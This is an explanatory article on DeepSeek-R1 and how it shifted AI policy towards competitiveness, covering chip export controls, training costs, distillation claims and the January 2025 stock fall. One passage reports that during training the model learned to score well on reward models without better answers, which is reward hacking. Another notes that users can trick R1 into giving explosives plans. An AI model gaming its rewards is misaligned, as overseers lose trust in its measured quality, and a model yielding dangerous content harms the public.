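# DeepSeek-R1 and the Turn to Competitiveness in AI Policy

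## AI policy before DeepSeek-R1, 2022 to January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from very large quantities of text and then produces text of its own. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. It came close to the best American models of the time, reportedly at a low training cost. DeepSeek released it with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds.

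A week later, on 27 January, US technology shares fell sharply, and politicians in Washington, Brussels and London began to cite R1 as a reason to treat AI policy mainly as a contest between countries or blocs. People who use this competitiveness framing judge a rule first by its effect on who leads. They see a duty to test models for dangerous abilities, for example, mainly as a burden that a rival may not share. It is hard to tell how much of the policy that followed R1 resulted from it, because the framing was older than the model. Washington had by then spent more than two years restricting China's access to AI chips, and since September 2024 several prominent plans in Europe, Britain and the United States had put growth or leadership first.

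### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Training a large model takes compute, or processing power, which developers measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Most compute comes from specialised chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. This gives the US government leverage, which it exercises through export controls. These rules ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries, or require the seller to get a licence first.

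The Commerce Department announced sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The main rule restricted advanced chips and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, and supplies for any factory in China making chips beyond a set level of sophistication (for processors, the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything finer). These further limits were meant to stop China from making its own substitutes for the chips it could no longer buy. Officials would presume against granting licences to supply such factories if a Chinese company owned them.

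The official reasons were military and political, and all concerned China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his "north star" was keeping sensitive technology away from China's military, intelligence and security services.

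Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", and presented the controls alongside $52 billion of public money for the American chip industry. Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, treats the October rules as the approach Sullivan had previewed.

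So from the start, the controls were meant both to keep chips out of weapons programmes and surveillance systems and to maximise the American lead. A good Chinese chatbot proves little about whether they achieved the first aim, but a Chinese model that nearly matches the best American ones needs explaining if they were meant to achieve the second. Officials never had to choose between the two aims, which left room for people to disagree later about what R1 had shown.

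On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the 2022 rules. Those rules had identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had designed a chip for China, the H800, to fit within that limit. The new rules, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), dropped the bandwidth test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its processing power relative to its size. Exporters of certain chips just below the thresholds had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

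The 2023 rules also barred companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China from obtaining controlled chips through a subsidiary in any other country without a licence. US officials still justified the controls on military grounds. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, cited China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security listed uses of advanced AI such as battlefield planning and radar jamming.

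### The AI Diffusion Framework and the belief behind it

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended export licensing to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the problem the regulation responded to. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and had increasingly rented computing power in data centres abroad instead of buying chips.

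The Framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access to American chips. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including some members of NATO and the European Union, faced a quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the limits. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence. Beyond that, a country in the quota group could import the equivalent of 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and security rules with those of the United States. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years on top of its country's quota.

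The legal text sets the quota in total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, scores about 15,800, so the national quota of 790 million for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

These quotas rested on the belief that leading models need very large numbers of the best chips. Commerce officials wrote, in a passage quoted by Gibson Dunn, that training compute is "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". The announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described large clusters of advanced chips as necessary to train the most advanced models. If that is right, a government that controls the chips can decide roughly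 how far behind others will be. Officials tried to do this. According to Gibson Dunn, they said they had set the limits for approved companies in the middle group about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need.

There was good evidence for the belief. According to a figure the British government published on the same day as the Framework, the best models of 2024 had taken about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as those of 2019. But in the preamble to its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed future improvement to the "scale and efficiency" of models, and efficiency is a second source of progress. Compute predicts performance well among developers who use similar methods. It predicts performance less well when somebody finds a method that gets more out of each chip, and a limit on chips does not directly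 prevent that.

The Framework brought model weights under export control for the first time, starting with models trained using 10^26 operations or more. It deliberately exempted models whose weights were already public, which left a further gap in the controls. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, regardless of how much computation their training used. A strong open release from any country, including China, would therefore reduce the number of American models under control.

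The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the Framework by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, as well as a duty, in Sullivan's words, to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Neither announcement named China, but both referred to "countries of concern", a list that included China. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, so the Framework cannot have affected the training of R1.

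### Growth and leadership, September 2024 to January 2025

Europe's turn to competitiveness began with a general worry about its economy. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, to study the EU's prospects. The Commission's web page for his report, *The future of European competitiveness*, lists slow productivity growth, an ageing population, high energy prices and stronger global competition as the background. Draghi delivered the report on 9 September 2024, more than four months before R1 was released.

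Draghi's *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) explicitly names China, alongside the United States, as an economy that Europe trails. The most important of its three areas for action is closing "the innovation gap with the US and China". In AI, Europe was much further behind the United States than behind China. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, 73 per cent of the foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) developed since 2017 came from the United States and 15 per cent from China; The Next Web (2024) gives the American share as about 70 per cent. Only 11 per cent of EU companies were using AI. Draghi warned that Europe might come to depend completely on foreign models, a concern that applied as much to American models as to Chinese ones.

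Draghi also saw AI as a "window" of opportunity for Europe, and ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) said in its headline that his report questioned the AI Act, the EU's new AI law. An official document had thus raised doubts about European AI rules on grounds of competitiveness by the autumn of 2024. The European Commission based its Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, a five-year economic programme, on Draghi's analysis, and the later simplification of EU digital rules had the same origin.

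The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January, a week before R1 came out. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, prepared it at the request of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The plan justifies its fifty recommendations as ways to increase economic growth. Clifford wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions among the companies building the most advanced systems. He proposed expanding the state's computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, speeding up planning permission for data centres and requiring every regulator to report each year on how it had helped innovation. The plan mentions China only once, in the foreword, where Kyle warns that Britain "risks falling behind" advances in the USA and China.

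Clifford treated safety work as compatible with these goals. He recommended that the government continue to fund and expand the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, because its expertise gave Britain influence abroad. He also appealed to national standing when he praised the country's light approach to regulation as an advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions".

US AI policy changed when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. Biden had combined export controls on chips with some oversight at home. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, his Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, and directed agencies to study the risks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and also the day DeepSeek released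 R1. The shared date means little, because the revocation had been expected for several months, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a legal alert published two days later. The Conference Board attributes the revocation to a concern, raised during the transition, that the order stifled innovation.

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the AI order but contains no argument about AI. The order is one of 78 items listed, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The general preamble contains complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention China or competition in technology.

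On 21 January 2025, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a company that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The backers' statement, published by OpenAI as *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), promised to "secure American leadership in AI", create hundreds of thousands of jobs and protect national security. The statement does not mention China, but Trump did at the event. According to the transcript in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he said "China is a competitor, and others are competitors", and added that the money would normally have gone abroad, particularly to China.

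The project was privately funded, as Defense One (2025) reported, and had been under way for some time. Larry Ellison of Oracle told reporters that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank recalled promising Trump $100 billion the month before, and said that the partners had signed the larger deal on 20 January. He credited Trump's election for the decision ("We wouldn't have decided unless you won"), but a guest at the White House could be expected to say so, and the buildings in Texas suggest a longer history. Both accounts make it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1, released the day before the announcement, had much influence on the project.

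Two days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of that policy. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Although "dominance" implies rivals, the order names none and doesn't mention China or DeepSeek.

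The Draghi report, the British plan and the Diffusion Framework all came out before R1. The president signed the order three days after the model's release, so its drafters could have read about R1, but nothing in the text suggests that it influenced them. An order to dismantle what remained of Biden's AI policy follows naturally from the revocation on the 20th.

Several policies were still undecided on 27 January, however. The new administration could keep, change or drop the Diffusion Framework before companies had to comply in May. The American action plan was due in July and had no content yet. Clifford had urged the British government to say quickly how it would regulate the most advanced models, and the EU had not yet acted on the doubts about its AI Act. R1 could have affected any of these decisions, how quickly governments made them, or only the arguments that politicians used to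 defend what they already wanted.

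## The model and what its training cost figure measured

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, set up DeepSeek in 2023 to do research towards artificial general intelligence, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. R1 was the company's second important release in about a month. The first was V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Training V3 took about 95 per cent of the computing in the final training runs behind R1. The cost figure of about $6 million that became famous with R1 was for V3.

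### The V3 base model

V3 is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, all the parameters are used to process every token (a word or part of a word). In a mixture of experts, engineers split large parts of the network into many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains that the router chooses eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token. The amount of computation needed for training depends mainly on how many parameters are used per token, so DeepSeek got the capacity of a very large model with roughly the computation of a much smaller one.

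DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a little under two months. Much of the arithmetic used eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. Shorter numbers speed up training and save memory, but rounding errors can spoil a training run. DeepSeek said it was the first to show that the method works on an extremely large model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, counters that leading American labs had used eight-bit training for some time.

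Because of the 2022 export limits, the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does. This is a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts are on different chips and the system has to send nearly every token back and forth between them. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled most of this traffic to happen while the chips were calculating. They also steered tokens towards experts on neighbouring chips, where the connections are faster.

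Most of these ideas had been used before. Google used a mixture of experts for machine translation in 2020, and DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, concludes that V3's architecture was not unexpected, though it adds that this is easier to see in hindsight. DeepSeek had introduced another component, multi-head latent attention, in its previous model, V2, in May 2024. This component compresses the working memory that a model keeps of a conversation. Patel and colleagues estimate that it reduces that memory by about 93 per cent and consider it the main reason why DeepSeek's models are cheap to run.

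### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek's researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero that used reinforcement learning alone (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely in future. The researchers started from V3-Base, which is V3 before DeepSeek tuned it to behave as a chatbot. They gave it problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and it wrote 16 answers to each. A simple program then checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and whether the answer had the required format, but the reasoning that led to the answer was not graded.

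The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works much better on a base model that already solves some hard problems, as Epoch AI points out. This is why V3 mattered so much to R1. The method also saves computing power, because the standard alternative needs a second model of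 similar size to predict rewards.

In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer, and it checked and revised its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, some mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general conversation.

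To make a usable product, Guo and colleagues went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages. First they fine-tuned it on a few thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style, which human annotators and V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers. They then applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third stage they collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on both sets. The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mix of checkable problems and general requests, with other models scoring the responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these scores as rewards only in the final 400 steps, because with longer use the model learned to score well without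 giving better answers.

The AIME score fell to 59.0 per cent after the first stage and recovered to 79.8 by the end, slightly above R1-Zero's. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. So reinforcement learning on checkable problems was enough to produce the mathematical ability, and the later stages mostly made the model more pleasant and useful.

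Guo and colleagues trained one of the scoring models on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They rate R1's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. Since the weights are public, others can also retrain the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

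### Results and price in January 2025

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which was OpenAI's best available reasoning model at the time. The figures are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | Subject | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 |
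| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | software engineering | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but fell clearly behind in factual knowledge. By Epoch AI's count, o1 was ahead in six of the 11 results that DeepSeek published for both models. DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. Epoch AI suspects that o1 was somewhat better overall, since labs tend to publish the results that suit them. The six results in which R1 trailed count against a stronger accusation by Patel and colleagues, that DeepSeek left out every benchmark in which R1 did not lead. Chatbot Arena, a website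 where users vote between two anonymous answers, provided more independent evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for style.

The difference in price was much larger. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. If so, the prices are weak evidence of how efficient either model was. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, a reasoning model that cost less than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks Google published, but it attracted little attention. By the end of January OpenAI had shown results for o3, a much stronger successor to o1.

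### The cost calculation

The V3 report gives the number of hours for which DeepSeek used its H800 chips and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The corresponding figures for R1 came out only in September 2025, when Guo and colleagues published an expanded version of their January paper in the journal *Nature*. Together they give this sum:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
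|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: tuning as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creation of training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1's own total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

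The final-run cost of R1, the rental price of the chip-hours used in its successful training runs, was about $5.87 million, including the base model. No one was billed this amount. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so $2 per chip-hour is a conventional price used to compare training runs.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the V3 figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes.) The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The R1 figure has similar gaps. Guo and colleagues first tested their methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and did not estimate the cost of that work.

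Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating even this narrow figure. Epoch AI checked it by estimating how much arithmetic the main run required. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An H800 can carry out at most about 1.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so 2.66 million chip-hours at that speed would yield 1.4 × 10^25. DeepSeek's reported figures therefore imply that it used about 23 per cent of its chips' theoretical maximum.

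That is an unremarkable rate, and Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. It attributed this to communication between the model's experts. The check relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens, which outsiders cannot verify, although they can count the parameters in the published weights. More tokens would have meant a higher cost, but Epoch AI found the reported 14.8 trillion in line with other models of V3's size.

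In January, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's own training cost about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later disclosed, and had warned that it was guessing at the number of answers per training step. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing R1 used because the number would reveal that it had more chips than it admitted. The September figures don't support this, because R1-Zero and R1 each ran on 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already described for V3.

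Some also suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, which American rules had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's engineering tricks make most sense for chips with slow connections. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek trained on H800s, though it does not prove that the company owned no other chips.

### What the company spent

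Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and the rest less powerful H20s. They said the "$6M" headline was wrong and compared it to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the whole cost.

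The server estimate is nearly 290 times V3's final-run cost, but both can be correct. The lower figure is roughly what someone who already had DeepSeek's code, data and experience would pay to rent 2,048 chips for two months and repeat the run. The higher figure covers about 25 times as many chips, which the hedge fund and the AI company bought over several years and also used for trading, research and answering users' questions. The cost of developing V3 and R1 lies somewhere in between. It would include failed experiments and the wages of about 150 staff, but not the chips that High-Flyer used for trading. DeepSeek reportedly offered some of those staff more than $1.3 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 alone that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

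The SemiAnalysis estimate is also much less certain than the chip-hours. CSIS says it rests on anonymous industry sources, and Patel and colleagues are confident only that spending on chips was at least $500 million. Other evidence does suggest large sums. CSIS cites *Financial Times* reporting that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent about $180 million on two data centres.

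Some comparisons with American companies wrongly set the cost of DeepSeek's final run against a rival's entire budget. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared final runs and total spending separately in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips, the number DeepSeek reportedly had, would have cost about $1 billion, and that the largest American labs had two or three times as many, though he could not confirm the reports about DeepSeek's stock. On these numbers, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper than an American one, but its total spending was of the same order of magnitude as that of the American labs.

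### An existing trend

Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than one should have expected, calling it "on-trend at best". Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and he guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which he estimated should roughly halve the cost again, so a training cost about one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal.

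If "a few" tens of millions means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much as Sonnet, which fits Amodei's conclusion. The weak step in his argument is his judgement of V3's quality. DeepSeek reported that V3 was comparable to Sonnet on standard benchmarks, and if that is right, V3 was slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei also had a stake in the matter, because he competed with DeepSeek and advocated stricter chip controls, including in this essay.

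CSIS reached much the same view from other evidence. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and architectures improve AI about threefold a year, and compares this with the steady progress of computer chips. In both cases, experts can predict the overall rate of improvement much better than they can predict who will achieve it. CSIS considers DeepSeek's innovations real. American university researchers had already reproduced some of the results, and although American firms had privately discovered some of the techniques, others were new. CSIS was surprised that a Chinese lab had made these advances first, with a team educated almost entirely in China. Amodei made the same point and called it geopolitically significant.

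Efficiency gains on this scale had also not led American companies to spend less. Amodei argued that they put the savings into training better models because more capable models are so valuable. The low cost of V3 therefore did not imply that the leading labs would need fewer chips. Many investors nevertheless concluded that they would, and sold technology shares on 27 January.

### How V3's cost became R1's

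DeepSeek published the V3 figure in December 2024, when few people outside the field were paying attention. R1 made the company famous a month later, but the first version of the R1 paper gave no cost, so reporters used the V3 figure. On 27 January, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company "says it made its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million". It put this at 3 to 5 per cent of the reported cost of o1. Both the two months and the $6 million were figures for V3, and DeepSeek had claimed neither for R1.

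Attributing the figure to R1 was a small error, since R1's own training added only $294,000, but treating the cost of a final training run as the full cost of building a model from scratch was a much larger one. Several people immediately objected to the second error. In the same article, McKenna quotes Gavin Baker, an investor who had read the exclusions in the V3 report and argued that a $6 million run was possible only for a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions on research. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for the same reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. CSIS agreed that the figure was a poor guide to total cost but pointed out that DeepSeek itself had not misled anyone.

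People who doubted DeepSeek's account also made errors. Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, and Elon Musk replied "Obviously". SemiAnalysis had estimated 50,000 Hopper chips of all kinds, most of them weaker than the H100. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay.

The confusion returned in September, when DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 figure. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* presented it as the cost of R1. This time the figure was for R1, but it excluded the base model, which accounted for 95 per cent of the computing. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, and The Decoder also noted the omission.

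### The distillation allegation

None of these estimates includes OpenAI's spending on research, from which DeepSeek benefited if it trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. DeepSeek did so openly with R1, using the 800,000 examples from the third stage of training to teach reasoning to smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It had also improved V3's reasoning with output from an early model of the R1 series. OpenAI's terms of service, however, forbid customers to use its models' output to build a competitor.

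On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In its public statement, OpenAI said more cautiously that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have" done so. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details when asked.

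Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the most specific claim. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft security researchers saw a group extract a large amount of data through the interface OpenAI sells to software developers. The researchers believed the group might be linked to DeepSeek. The timing fits, since DeepSeek was then preparing V3 and R1. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the records, and the report does not establish what the group did with the data.

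CSIS considered the evidence for distillation quite strong, mainly because early versions of DeepSeek's models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. The models could also have learned this reply without deliberate distillation, because by 2024 the web was full of text that ChatGPT had written, and a model trained on web pages would absorb some of it. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had collected from web pages without intending to. However, their statement that they did not deliberately include OpenAI's output covers only the last phase of V3's main training.

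It is also unclear how much distillation could have contributed to R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps from users, so nobody could copy them, although Nolan notes that the step-by-step answers users did see might have been enough to help. R1-Zero is the best evidence against a large contribution. DeepSeek says the model's mathematical ability came from rewards for correct answers, with no worked examples from any other model. Distillation could more plausibly have improved V3-Base, which had to be good enough for those rewards to have an effect. Baker thought DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position.

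404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked the accusation, pointing out that OpenAI was complaining of unfair and unpaid use of data after building its own models on other people's work. Enforcement was the more practical problem for American policy. CSIS doubted that winning in a US court would do much to restrain a company in China, and worried that labs might stop investing in research if rivals could copy the results cheaply.

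OpenAI repeated the allegation a year later, in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. The company accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

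## The market fall of 27 January 2025 and Washington's first response

Investors took a week to react to R1. Share prices moved mainly between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Bank of Italy economist Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses and the first figures on the model's use to circulate. The most visible sign of use was that, by that Monday, DeepSeek's free chat assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store.

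Little of the technical information was new, but many investors were hearing of V3 and R1 for the first time, often together with the misread $6 million figure.

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent that Monday, cutting its market value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). The loss was more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set the September before. Other companies that supply AI data centres also fell. The chip designer Broadcom lost 17.4 per cent, its competitor Marvell 19.1 per cent, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, 7 per cent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. The main index of American semiconductor shares had its worst day since March 2020. Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025) reports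 that electricity companies fell too, because investors had expected data centres to need a great deal of power. The market as a whole fell much less, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down 3.1 per cent and Morningstar's broad index of US shares down 1.45 per cent.

### What the sellers believed

Sellers had two worries. The first was that AI would need less computing than expected. If a company could train and run a model as good as R1 on so few chips, the industry's plans to buy far more of them looked excessive. The second was about who would profit. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, that the market was behaving as if a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains. In that case, a company would be foolish to spend ten times as much to be first. Trager added that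 nobody yet knew whether this was true. Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes both worries in *DeepSeek*, writing that markets feared Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued.

The losses fit the worry about computing better than the worry about profits. Shares in companies that sell chips fell most, while those of Meta and Amazon, which buy chips in huge quantities, rose by 1.9 and 0.2 per cent. Meta develops its own models, so its shares should have fallen if investors had mainly expected Chinese developers to displace American ones. Cheaper AI, however, would lower Meta's costs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 4.2 per cent and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, lost 2.1 per cent, so the worry about profits probably had some effect too.

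### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, responded to the sell-off the same day. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many more uses for cheaper steam power. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) describes how the idea spread through the industry that week. Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America analysts made the same argument on 28 January. They expected businesses to adopt AI faster as products became "simultaneously smarter and cheaper".

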